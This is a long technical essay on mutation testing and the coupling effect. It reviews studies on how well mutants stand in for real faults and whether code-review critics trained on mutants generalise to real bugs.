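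The competent programmer hypothesis therefore fits only some of a language model's mistakes. It fits small errors in code that otherwise does what was requested, but it can fail when the code solves a different problem, because the correct program may then have little in common with it. A short edit can still fix a misunderstanding if the only mistake is a wrong unit or constant.

None of these classifications measures how common each fault is in practice. The best recent figures cover bugs in established projects, where most of the code predates heavy use of coding agents. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and fixed by the maintainers over the next 18 months. They also had AI agents search the same code for bugs. The table gives five of their 33 bug types.

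| Bug type | Share of bugs that maintainers fixed | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Wrong arithmetic and comparisons, which the classic operators imitate best, make up about a tenth of the bugs that maintainers fixed. The other four rows are all kinds of omission and together make up about 37%. These numbers are approximate, since a manual check of 100 bugs in the collection rejected 12.

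Mutants therefore cover only some of the faults that a critic will meet, and they mostly leave out errors of omission and misunderstanding. The faults they do cover are worth including, but the agents already tend to report wrong expressions rather than missing branches, and a critic trained only on operator swaps would get even more practice at finding what such models already look for.

Larger deletions extend the region somewhat. SWE-smith, the toolkit from the previous section, has rules that remove whole conditionals and loops, and a rule that drops part of an expression could remove the century rule from `is_leap`. But an operator can only delete a case that the reference program handles in a separate piece of code. Deletion also tends to leave traces that wouldn't exist if the programmer had never thought of the case. For example, a comment, an unused variable or a helper function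 may remain and reveal what is missing.

It would be better to train on mistakes that models make naturally, but these are harder to collect. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) study programs that contain both human and model-written bugs, but they asked GPT-5 and a smaller model to plant the model-written ones. They say that collecting natural model bugs at scale is infeasible because it is often unclear where code came from and much of it is private. This seems too pessimistic for short functions, because anyone can ask a model to solve a problem that has tests and keep the solutions that fail. The SWE-smith team did something similar when they had a model rewrite functions from their descriptions. But a failing solution doesn't come with a record of where the fault is, and getting that record was the reason for using mutants in the first place.

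### Changing the task instead of the code

One response to the gap is to mutate the task description instead of the code. Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2025), in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, start from a description of what a program should do and hide one word at a time. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, suggests a replacement for each hidden word. GPT-3.5 then writes a program for each altered description. Each program is one that someone might have written after misreading the original task.

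One of their tasks is to sort the values at the even positions of a list and leave the others where they are. In one altered description, "even" becomes "odd". In Python, a correct program for each version could look like this:

```python
# Original task: sort the values at even positions
def sort_even(values):
    result = list(values)
    result[::2] = sorted(values[::2])
    return result

# Altered task: sort the values at odd positions
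def sort_even(values):
    result = list(values)
    result[1::2] = sorted(values[1::2])
    return result
```

For the list 5, 6, 3, 4, the first returns 3, 6, 5, 4 and the second returns 5, 4, 3, 6. The two programs have similar code here because this Python is very compact. In the experiment, which used 29 short Java problems, the mutants from altered descriptions differed from the original programs by 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for those from the traditional method.

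The mutants also behaved differently. Hamidi and colleagues report that traditional mutants did not subsume 55% of the intent-based ones, so tests that kill the traditional mutants could still miss that 55%. Tests chosen to kill every traditional mutant missed 23% of the hardest mutants from all the methods combined. The "traditional" mutants came from µBERT, which uses a model to replace single tokens, so a comparison with fixed operators might give different results.

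Hamidi and colleagues designed the method for testing, but it could suit critics well. The critic would see the original task and the program written for the altered one. The record of the changed word would explain the fault in terms of the task, for example that the code sorts the odd positions instead of the even ones. An ordinary mutant comes with no such explanation. The drawback is that the label no longer identifies a faulty line. A programmer would have to compare two quite different programs to locate the fault, and it may not be in any single place.

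The explanation can also be incomplete, because the model that writes the program can make other mistakes. For example, the Java program that the paper prints for the "odd" description sorts the values from the odd positions but then puts them all at the end of the list instead of back in the odd positions. For the list 5, 6, 3, 4, it returns 5, 3, 4, 6, but the correct output for the altered task is 5, 4, 3, 6. A critique that mentioned only the confusion of odd and even would miss this second bug, and a grader that relied on the changed word might mark a correct report of it as a false alarm. Also running the program on tests for the altered task would catch such bugs, but somebody would have to write those tests.

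## Do tests that catch small faults also catch complex ones?

Tests that catch small faults usually also catch complex faults that are combinations of small ones. When researchers put two mutations into one program, tests that catch either mutation alone nearly always catch the pair. This holds less reliably for real faults. In two large studies, roughly 70% of real faults had a matching mutant, meaning one caught only by tests that also expose the fault. Testers care about this because most real mistakes are larger than a single mutation. The difference in size hardly matters if tests that catch small mutants also catch the larger faults.

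### Two versions of the claim

The *coupling effect* is the hypothesis that tests which detect all simple faults also detect most complex ones. The best-known early study of it is Offutt (1992). According to Liu's reading notes on the study, a fault is simple if changing a single source statement once would fix it, and complex otherwise.

Offutt separated two claims. The *mutation coupling effect* is only about mutants. Let ms₁ be the mutation score of a test set T on the first-order mutants of a program P, and let ms_k be its score on mutants with k changes. The claim is that

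$$ms_1(P,T) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; ms_k(P,T) \approx 1 \quad \text{for } k \ge 2$$

The *general coupling effect* is the same claim applied to complex faults of every kind, including real ones. It is much stronger because a mutant with three changes still consists entirely of edits that an operator can make, whereas a real fault may be a missing feature or the wrong algorithm.

The "approximately" in the formula is necessary because people can construct complex faults that escape the tests. Budd and colleagues considered a version without it. They asked whether tests that distinguish P from every mutant in a small subset of Φ, the set of programs "close" to P, also distinguish P from the rest of Φ. Programs equivalent to P are excluded throughout.

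The answer is provably yes for some restricted kinds of program. One kind is the decision table, a list of rules in which each rule marks every condition "yes", "no" or "don't care" and lists the actions to perform. A mutant changes one "don't care" to "yes" or "no". If every rule has a different set of actions, and the tests exercise every rule, then tests that kill all the mutants also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions.

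If two rules can share the same actions, the answer may be no. Budd and colleagues give a counterexample with four conditions, which amounts to this in Python:

```python
# Reference program
def act(a, b, c, d):
    return a == c

# A different program
def act(a, b, c, d):
    return b == d
```

Written as a decision table, the reference program has four rules with two "don't care" entries each, which makes 16 mutants. Eight of the 16 possible inputs are enough to kill them all. The other program matches the reference program on those eight inputs and is wrong on the remaining eight, so a test set with a perfect mutation score can fail to detect a program that is wrong half the time.

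### How one fault can hide another

Tests can also miss a complex fault when its parts cancel out, which testers call *masking*. The reference program below adds k to x and then subtracts k, so it always returns x.

```python
# Reference program
def f(x, k):
    y = x + k
    return y - k

# Fault A: the first line subtracts k
def f(x, k):
    y = x - k
    return y - k

# Fault B: the second line adds the absolute value of k
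def f(x, k):
    y = x + k
    return y + abs(k)

# Both faults
def f(x, k):
    y = x - k
    return y + abs(k)
```

| Inputs | Reference program | Fault A | Fault B | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, k = 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 0, k = −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The test with k = 1 catches each fault alone but misses the two together. With both faults, the function returns x − k + |k|, which equals x when k is zero or positive. When k is negative, the result is too large by 2|k|.

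This doesn't contradict the mutation coupling effect, because one test is not enough to kill every first-order mutant of this program. For example, an operator that inserts absolute values could turn the last line into `return y - abs(k)`. This mutant is correct when k is zero or positive, so only a test with a negative k can kill it. Any such test also exposes the double fault. Trying to kill a large set of small mutants leads the tester to try many kinds of input, and complex faults tend to fail on some of them.

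Budd and colleagues describe a similar case in a Fortran routine that counts how many data values fall into each of several intervals. A planted fault made the routine use the upper limit of the data range as the number of intervals. On a different line, a mutant replaces a variable with the constant 1. To kill that mutant, a tester needs a data value that is below 1 but above the upper limit, so the upper limit must also be below 1. With that limit, the faulty program gets zero or fewer intervals and tries to use an array position that doesn't exist, so a test written for one line exposes a fault in another. The planted fault was small, though, so this case shows how coupling works but not that it extends to large faults.

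### Why masking should be rare

In How Tai Wah's model, a program is a chain of q functions, each with the same n possible values for its input and output. Every possible function is equally likely to be the faulty version. A single test then misses about 1/n of the combined faults, and a pair of tests misses about 1/n². Coupling weakens as q gets close to n.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce give this account of Wah's work in *The Theory of Composite Faults* (2017). They object that many real functions return a different type of value from the one they take, and that faulty versions are not all equally likely. For example, a mistake in a sorting function may leave a list badly sorted, but it will hardly ever turn the function into a random shuffle.

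Their own theory needs only two functions. Suppose a program first applies g and then h, and that each contains a fault, which turns them into g_a and h_b. A test with input i catches the first fault when it occurs alone, so g_a(i) differs from g(i). The second fault masks the first on this test if

$$h_b(g_a(i)) = h(g(i))$$

Suppose h takes one of m values and returns one of n. Then nᵐ different functions could stand in its place. Masking requires one particular output for one particular input and leaves the other outputs free, so nᵐ⁻¹ of these functions mask the first fault. The share is

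$$\frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = \frac{1}{n}$$

and the test still catches the first fault with probability 1 − 1/n. If h returns a 32-bit integer, n is about 4.3 billion and masking should almost never happen. If h returns only true or false, n is 2 and the formula predicts masking half the time. The theory is therefore much more reassuring about functions that return numbers or text than about yes/no checks.

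The calculation still gives every replacement for h equal weight. Gopinath and colleagues argue that the result also holds when the faulty versions must resemble the original code. But related faults can be far from random. In the example with x and k, both faults involve k, and for positive k the second adds back exactly what the first took away.

The theory also leaves out faults that cannot be assigned to separate functions. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a line that swaps two variables:

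```python
x, y = y, x    # correct
x, y = x, y    # two names changed
```

The faulty line has two changed names, but they take effect in a single step, so the theory treats them as one new fault. Two separable faults, by contrast, can fail together only on inputs where at least one of them fails alone. In the example with x and k, neither fault has any effect when k is 0, and the pair has none either. Inseparable faults may fail on other inputs too, so tests that catch each change alone may miss the two together.

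### How often masking happens

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. All of Offutt's results supported the coupling effect for the class of faults he studied. According to Gopinath and colleagues, tests for first-order mutants killed up to 99% of second-order mutants in early experiments, and 99% of a sample of third-order ones. They also studied real programs from 25 projects and found that tests that caught a fault alone still caught it in combination with others more than 99% of the time.

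In *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*, Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016) combined random pairs of first-order mutants from the same class to make 10,153 second-order mutants of 17 open-source Java projects. Only 71 of these (0.70%) survived even though the tests killed at least one of their two parts. Another 13 died although both parts survived. The projects' own tests killed between 46% and 95% of the first-order mutants, so such masking can be rare even when the tests are far from perfect. The one clear exception was the small project ScribeJava, where 6 of the 26 second-order mutants were masked. The unexpected results there came from very small classes in which the two mutations directly affected each other.

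Random pairs probably make masking look rarer than it is among real faults, because two mutations in unrelated lines can hardly interact. Oh, Lee and Yoo (2021), in *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect*, measured how often a change at one place in a program alters a value at another. They then made second-order mutants at pairs of places and counted those that were harder to kill than either mutation alone. They tested two small C programs. Pairs of places with no measured influence on each other gave an average of 0.1 such mutants out of 500 in one program and 0.6 in the other. The 10% of connected pairs with the strongest influence gave 12.9 and 11.8.

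That is only about 2.5%, but it is many times the rate for unconnected places. Programmers' mistakes may well be connected more often than random mutations are. For example, someone who misunderstands what `k` means could easily make matching mistakes in both lines of `f`.

### Testing the claim on real faults

The standard study of real faults is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), by Just, Jalali and colleagues. The team searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, 321,000 lines of code in total, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They found 1,179 candidates, dropped any that would not compile or that no test could reproduce, and separated the fixes from unrelated edits by hand, which left 357 real faults.

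For each fault, they looked for a *triggering test*, one that fails on the faulty version because of the fault but passes on the fixed version. They then compared the set of tests that do not expose the fault with the same set plus a triggering test. Some faults had several triggering tests, which gave 480 pairs of test sets.

The team used Major, the rule-based Java tool, to generate 230,000 mutants by replacing constants and operators, modifying branch conditions and deleting statements. They mutated the fixed version of each class that a bug fix had changed. They counted a fault as coupled to mutants if a test that exposed it also killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled.

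Part of this result comes from *statement coverage*, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. If a triggering test is the first to run some piece of code, it will kill many of the mutants there, whatever the real fault is. Just and colleagues therefore separated the tests that increased coverage from those that did not:

| | Coverage increased | Coverage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering tests | 222 | 258 |
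| Tests that killed at least one new mutant | 94% | 59% |
| New mutants killed per test, on average | 28 | 2 |

The second column is the fairer test, because a developer who wants more coverage can measure it directly, with much less effort than mutation testing takes. With coverage held constant, a typical real fault was coupled to about two mutants. In 40% of these cases the triggering test killed no new mutants, and in another 45% it killed one to three. A tester who tried only a small sample of the mutants could easily miss the few coupled to a fault.

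With coverage unchanged, real faults were most often coupled to mutants that replaced a conditional operator (such as "and" with "or"), replaced a relational operator, or deleted a statement. Just and colleagues suggest that these mutants often survive tests that merely run the altered line. The first two kinds usually sit inside conditions, where only certain values reveal the change. Many of the deleted statements only have side effects, such as updating a stored value, which a test must check specifically.

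The measure has a weakness that affects how much the 73% can prove. The coupling effect says that tests which kill mutants will catch the fault. Just and colleagues started from tests that catch the fault and checked whether they kill mutants. If a fault is coupled, a tester working through the surviving mutants would have had a reason to write another test near the fault. But several different tests may kill the same mutant, and the one that the tester writes might still miss the fault. (The study also found that test sets which kill more mutants tend to detect more real faults, a separate question from coupling.)

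### The faults that no mutant matched

The other 95 faults had no coupled mutant. Just and colleagues inspected each one and sorted them by whether a better set of operators could have helped:

| What would be needed | Faults | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | Missing statement that changes the flow of control (12); arguments in the wrong order (6); missing argument (5); similar library function called by mistake (2) |
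| A new operator | 7 | Missing call that should process a value (4); direct access to a stored value that needs processing first (2); wrong type conversion (1) |
| No fitting operator | 63 | Wrong or oversimplified algorithm (37); code that should not be there (7); similar function in the same program called by mistake (5); numerical errors such as overflow (4); others (10) |

Here is one fault of each kind, in the original Java:

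```java
// Stronger operator: the programmer left out a return statement
    }
    return false;        // the fix adds this line
}
case 4: {

// New operator: the programmer forgot to escape some text for HTML
return ... + toolTipText + ...;                                 // faulty
return ... + ImageMapUtilities.htmlEscape(toolTipText) + ...;   // fixed

// No fitting operator: the product can overflow
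if (u * v == 0)              // faulty
if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))    // fixed
```

Deletion operators usually skip `return` statements to avoid producing code that doesn't compile, but an operator could check which ones are safe to remove and delete only those. For the second fault, a new operator could replace a function call with the value passed to it if the types match.

The third fault looks small, but it is hard to reproduce with a mutation rule. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits, so 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as 0, and the faulty line wrongly treats one of the numbers as zero. Nothing in the fixed line would lead a rule to multiply u by v. Ordinary tests with zero and non-zero numbers can kill the usual mutants of that line, and a test with huge numbers would then kill no more of them.

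The largest group is the 37 faults that developers fixed by changing or rewriting an algorithm. Nearly half of the 63 faults without a fitting operator came from Commons Math, a library of mathematical functions. Adding all the missing operators could raise the share of coupled faults from 73% to about 82%, if they worked as intended. The remaining 18% or so appear to be beyond this kind of mutation.

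### A stricter measure

Gay and Salahirad set a higher standard in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023). They used 144 real faults from the same five programs and 31 operators from another tool, muJava++, and mutated only the lines that the bug fix changed. They scored each of the 32,002 mutants from 0 to 10, based on which tests failed and why. The table groups some of the scores.

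| Score | What happened | Share of mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mutant did not compile | 20.6% |
| 1 | No test failed | 18.3% |
| 2 | Only tests that do not expose the real fault failed | 11.4% |
| 3–6 | Some of the triggering tests failed, but not all | 21.4% |
| 7–8 | All the triggering tests failed, but at least one for a different reason | 9.3% |
| 9 | All the triggering tests failed for the same reasons as on the real fault, and other tests failed too | 9.0% |
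| 10 | Exactly the triggering tests failed, for the same reasons | 9.9% |

A test fails for the same reason on two programs if the same check fails or the same kind of error occurs, even if the wrong answers differ. If the correct result is 10, a mutant that returns 7 and code with a real fault that returns 12 fail for the same reason.

Gay and Salahirad call a mutant strongly coupled if it scores 10. The median score was 2, and 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled. They report that 51.03% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, though their count of 74 out of 144 faults gives 51.4%. The share was about 60% for faults in the mathematical library but only 27% for faults in Closure, a compiler for JavaScript. Closure checks its own data structures for validity, and these checks caught many of the mutants and made large numbers of tests fail.

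The 9.92% is a share of mutants and the 73% from Just and colleagues is a share of faults, so the two are not comparable. A single fault can have one mutant that represents it perfectly and hundreds that represent it poorly. The 9.92% also depends on how the mutants were chosen. Gay and Salahirad mutated only the changed lines, and they cite an earlier study in which fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real fault.

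The 51.03% and the 73% are both shares of faults, but they rest on different definitions. Suppose that tests 1 and 2 expose a real fault, while tests 3, 4 and 5 pass on it. The two measures would treat five possible mutants as follows:

| Tests that fail on the mutant | Just and colleagues | Gay and Salahirad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, for the same reasons as on the real fault | Coupled | 10 |
| 1 and 2, for different reasons | Coupled | 8 |
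| Only 1, for the same reason | Coupled | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3, with 1 and 2 failing for the same reasons | Not coupled | 9 |
| Only 3 | Not coupled | 2 |

Just and colleagues accept a mutant even if it fails only one of the triggering tests, for any reason, as long as the tests the tester already had miss it. (Gay and Salahirad read this definition too loosely when they say that a failure of any test would count.) A mutant that also fails test 3 doesn't count, because the tester already had that test and would have learned nothing new from the mutant.

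The looser measure is more useful to a tester, because a mutant can show that a test is missing without reproducing a fault exactly. The 51.03% therefore doesn't mean that tests written for mutants would miss half of all real faults. The stricter measure is more relevant to a researcher who wants to use a mutant in place of the real fault.

### Coupling at Google

Both studies drew on the same five Java programs. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence from a much wider range of software. At Google, developers who submit a code change can see surviving mutants as comments in the code review and write tests to kill them. Google's mutation testing system generated 14,730,562 mutants over six years.

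The team used these nearly 15 million mutants to study how developers behave. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived there. The amount of testing did not grow in a comparison group that saw only coverage results. Projects chose whether to use the system, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results, although the team checked several alternative explanations and rejected them.

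The coupling result comes from a separate experiment on 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants in C++, Java, Python and Go. For each bug, the team mutated the lines the fix changed, both before and after the fix. They counted a bug as coupled if the existing tests missed at least one mutant that was caught once the developers added their tests for the bug. By this definition, 1,043 bugs (70%) were coupled. Most of the coupled mutants came from an operator that removes a block of statements.

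The 70% is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found, but it may be slightly too high. The fixes were large, with a median of 46.5 affected lines, and the team did not remove unrelated edits from them. Tests for something else in the same change may therefore have killed some of the coupled mutants. The experiment also does not show that mutants would have prevented these bugs, because nobody knows which tests the developers would have written in response.

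The experiment also produced good evidence that small faults are coupled to each other. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. A test written to kill one mutant will therefore usually kill the others on that line too.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar figure for security flaws, with 71 of 100 recent entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities coupled to a mutation. The researchers judged coupling from patterns in the code and did not compare which tests fail, so this is weaker evidence about tests than the other two figures.

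Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the 459 bugs that had no coupled mutant. They judged that 14 needed a stronger operator, 13 needed a new one, often to replace one name with another, and 23 had no obvious operator. The 23 included subtle changes to settings and mistakes in high-level specifications. They conclude that mutants can help a tester check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. The 37 faulty algorithms in the earlier study are consistent with this. A tester whose tests kill every mutant can be fairly confident that those tests will catch combinations of small mistakes, but still needs tests based on what the program is supposed to do.

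## Does the coupling effect carry over to a critic that reads code?

The coupling effect doesn't automatically carry over to a critic that reads code. Researchers established it for tests, whose outcomes depend only on what a program does, whereas a critic works from the program's text. It can catch a mutant because the altered line looks odd, but miss a real fault that has the same effect and looks normal. Some of what a critic learns from mutants may still help with real faults, especially if the critic works out what the code does on particular inputs. The few relevant experiments suggest that the transfer is partial.

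### Behaviour and text

Let f_P be the function that a program P computes. A test t runs P on some input and checks the result. If we ignore differences in speed, then for any two programs P and Q

$$f_P = f_Q \;\Rightarrow\; t(P) = t(Q)$$

Two programs P and Q can compute the same function but have very different texts, so a critic's verdicts C(P) and C(Q) may differ.

The evidence for coupling is all about program behaviour. The calculations of how often one fault masks another compare outputs, and the studies of real faults compare lists of failing tests. Neither shows whether a reader who notices one fault would notice the other. For example, the two faulty versions of `first_word` fail the same tests, but only one contains the odd-looking `if True:`.

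The coupling effect also depends on stored tests, which a critic doesn't have. When a tester adds an empty-string test to kill a mutant, that test runs on every later version of the program. Training a critic on the same mutant only changes its weights slightly. How it responds to the next program depends on whether it learned to check how code handles empty strings or to flag the mutant's `if True:`.

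### Measuring tests and teaching a critic

Mutants used to measure a test suite can look like anything, as long as they are at least as hard to detect as real faults. Ojdanic and colleagues describe the key assumption of mutation testing as being that tests that catch all the mutants will probably catch the real faults too.

A critic trained on mutants has to generalise from them, so it matters what they look like and how common each kind is. Suppose a critic catches 95% of wrong expressions but only 40% of missing branches. It catches 89.5% of the faults in a set with nine wrong expressions for every missing branch, but only 45.5% if the proportions are reversed. Training on the first set would also do little to improve how well it catches missing branches. A tester doesn't have this problem, because a single surviving mutant of a rare kind is enough to prompt a new test.

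*DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) compares mutation testing with training a bug detector. When a mutant goes undetected, a tester adds a test, whereas a training program adjusts the detector. The paper's detectors did best on the kind of mutant they had trained on. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) similarly reports that a detector's recall, the share of bugs it finds, fell by 56% when real bugs replaced injected ones.

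The proportion of correct code also matters. He et al. cite an estimate that correct programs outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to 1. At that ratio, a critic that wrongly flags 1% of correct programs raises about 20 false alarms for every buggy program, although it would look excellent on a set that was half buggy.

### Code that looks edited

A mutation operator changes one part of a program and leaves the rest as it was, so the altered part often doesn't fit. A critic can learn to spot the misfit and skip the harder work of comparing the code's behaviour with the task. Here is an example in which the task is to return the average of a list of whole numbers, or 0 if the list is empty:

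```python
# Reference program
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)

# Mutant: the total starts at 1
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    total = 1
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)

# Plausible real fault: no check for an empty list
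def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)

# Odd but correct: the last line takes the extra 1 away
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    total = 1
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return (total - 1) / len(numbers)
```

Running totals nearly always start at 0. The last column shows what happens if a critic has learned only to object when one doesn't:

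| Version | Result for 2, 4 | Result for an empty list | Critic that looks for odd starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 3 | 0 | No report (right) |
| Mutant | 3.5 | 0 | Reports a fault (right) |
| No check for an empty list | 3 | Crash | No report (missed fault) |
| Odd but correct | 3 | 0 | Reports a fault (false alarm) |

If the training data contained only the first two versions, this critic would get a perfect score.

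Other operators also leave signs of the change. Changing `<` to `<=` can produce `while i <= len(items)`, which experienced programmers recognise as a likely mistake without knowing what the loop is for. Replacing a function call can produce `smallest = max(values)`, where the name contradicts the code. Mutation also leaves comments unchanged, so a line that now starts at row 0 may sit below a comment about skipping the header. These contradictions are fair evidence of a fault, but a programmer who misunderstood the task would usually write names and comments that agree with the mistake.

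The comments that language models sometimes add to their own mutants are even cruder. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) quotes one that begins "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated".

Oddness can be measured. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) uses a language model that assigns a probability to a piece of code, and scores a mutation by

$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{mutated code})}{P(\text{original code})}$$

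A strongly negative score means the mutation made the code much less probable. The method puts these mutants first, on the grounds that improbable code tends to have more bugs. *µBERT* (2022) instead uses a language model to make natural-looking mutants, because unnatural ones often just crash or loop forever. µBERT's approach seems safer for a critic's training data, since a very improbable edit is the easiest kind to spot without understanding it.

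### When the text changes and the behaviour doesn't

If models found faults purely by working out what the code does, renaming a variable or reordering functions would make no difference to their answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that check this. In these studies, researchers rewrite a program without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, and see whether the model's answer changes. They don't need to know the right answer, only that it should be the same for both versions.

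In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this kind for finding faults. They started from 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a description of its purpose, and inserted four kinds of fault by rule: loop limits off by one, misplaced `return` statements, swapped Boolean operators and swapped arithmetic operators. They asked ten language models to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, they edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the model again. In 78% of cases the model no longer found the fault.

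In one example, a program is meant to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but a loop stops one row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the faulty line. After the team renamed a function and a variable and added a misleading comment, the model flagged a harmless line instead.

The next table shows how often the models found the fault again after each kind of edit, averaged over the models.

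| Edit | Fault found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Code that never runs or has no effect | 20.4% |

Reordering the functions in Java files, which adds nothing misleading, cut accuracy by 83%. The position of the fault also mattered. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last quarter. Haroon and colleagues point out that methods which locate faults by running tests are robust to such edits.

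The 78% probably overstates the problem. The team retested only programs that a model had got right once, and the procedure doesn't include a second run on the unchanged program, so some failures may occur because the first answer was lucky. The models also had to give an exact line number, and inserted code makes lines harder to count. Some of the edits were strange, and one sample comment, "Summon ancient dragons", could distract a human reviewer too. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) separates natural from unnatural edits for this reason, and finds that the unnatural ones make code much less predictable to language models. Still, these objections can hardly explain the whole loss, and the faults were the kind that a mutation tool produces by rule.

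Names and comments also affect models that grade code. According to *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), model judges favour programs with longer variable names and with positive comments about the code, even when the programs are functionally equivalent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in Haroon and colleagues' study, is now more than a year old, and current models may be more robust. The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examined models' reports on real security flaws and found that even correct verdicts often rested on flawed reasoning. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the same models run inside a different agent, the software that gives a model tools and steps to follow. Testing a model on its own therefore can't establish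 how robust a critic built on it will be.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

A critic that had learned only to flag unusual code would still find some real faults. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) studied 8,296 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects, using a simple language model that predicts code from the tokens around it. Lines with bugs were less predictable than other lines, and the code became more predictable once programmers had fixed it. Inspecting the least predictable lines first worked about as well as using two established bug-finding tools.

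It would probably do worse on omissions. Ray and colleagues left out changes that only added lines, because they wanted to locate faulty lines in the old code. Their result is therefore weak evidence about faults like the missing check in `average`. It is also weak evidence about code from language models, because their mistakes can look normal.

A critic can also work more like a test. If it runs the code, it has evidence that depends only on behaviour. Bottman and Oblomkov's requirement of a failing input has a similar effect. The critic would get no credit for saying that `total = 1` looks odd. It would have to give an input such as 2 and 4, and running the odd but correct version on that input would show that the critic was wrong to flag it. This protects better against false alarms than against missed faults, because a critic that calls a program correct gives no input to check.

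A critic that must find failing inputs for many different mutants has to get used to trying varied inputs, as a tester does. If it does the same with unfamiliar code, it is in effect writing tests, so the evidence from the coupling studies applies to those tests.

Working through what the code does before judging it can help a critic even if it doesn't run the code. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Three of the models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when the prompt told them to trace the logic step by step before giving a verdict. The same instruction didn't help when the verdict came first.

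### What coupling would mean for a critic

The closest equivalent of the coupling effect for critics would be that a critic that finds nearly all mutants also finds most real faults. To qualify, the critic must identify the actual fault, not just call the program buggy. It must also have a low rate of false alarms, because otherwise a critic that objected to everything would qualify.

Someone who trains critics needs to know about improvement rather than perfection. Let d_M be the share of mutants in which a critic finds the fault, and d_R the same share for real faults, both measured on programs that were not in the training data. If training on mutants raises these shares by Δd_M and Δd_R while false alarms stay constant, the strength of the coupling could be defined as

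$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta d_R}{\Delta d_M}$$

If a critic improves from 60% to 90% on mutants and from 40% to 46% on real faults, κ is 6/30, or 0.2. A value near 1 would mean that improvement on mutants carries over almost fully to real faults. A negative value would mean that training on mutants makes the critic worse at finding real faults.

Comparisons between mutants and real faults are easy to get wrong. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports that the best of five models scored 0.847 out of 1 on changes with inserted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the artificial ones. The team also extracted the right answers for the real changes automatically from the fixes. Much of the gap may therefore come from these differences rather than from how the bugs arose.

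Mahmud's comparison is much better controlled. Forty-two of the hardware designs had both a mutant and a real bug made by a code-writing model. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible token, whereas a model's bug sits in code written to look right. That is plausible, but the real bugs may also have had subtler effects, such as failing on fewer inputs.

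*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring κ. Instead of training critics, the team studied the hidden states of four small language models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a program. They averaged the hidden states over correct programs and over faulty ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a signal of correctness. A new program scores high if its hidden states point in the same direction as that difference.

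One version of the signal was built from mutants and another from language models' incorrect solutions. Each version was then used to pick the correct program from four candidates, where chance accuracy is 25%.

| Set of problems | Signal from mutants: telling solutions from new mutants | Signal from mutants: picking one of four | Signal from failed attempts: picking one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
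| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, whose problems use external libraries, the signal from mutants did not help with independent attempts, partly because the team had used mutants to choose which layer of the model to read. Choosing the layer on the benchmark instead raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. On HumanEval, which has simpler problems, the signal carried over almost as well as the one from failed attempts.

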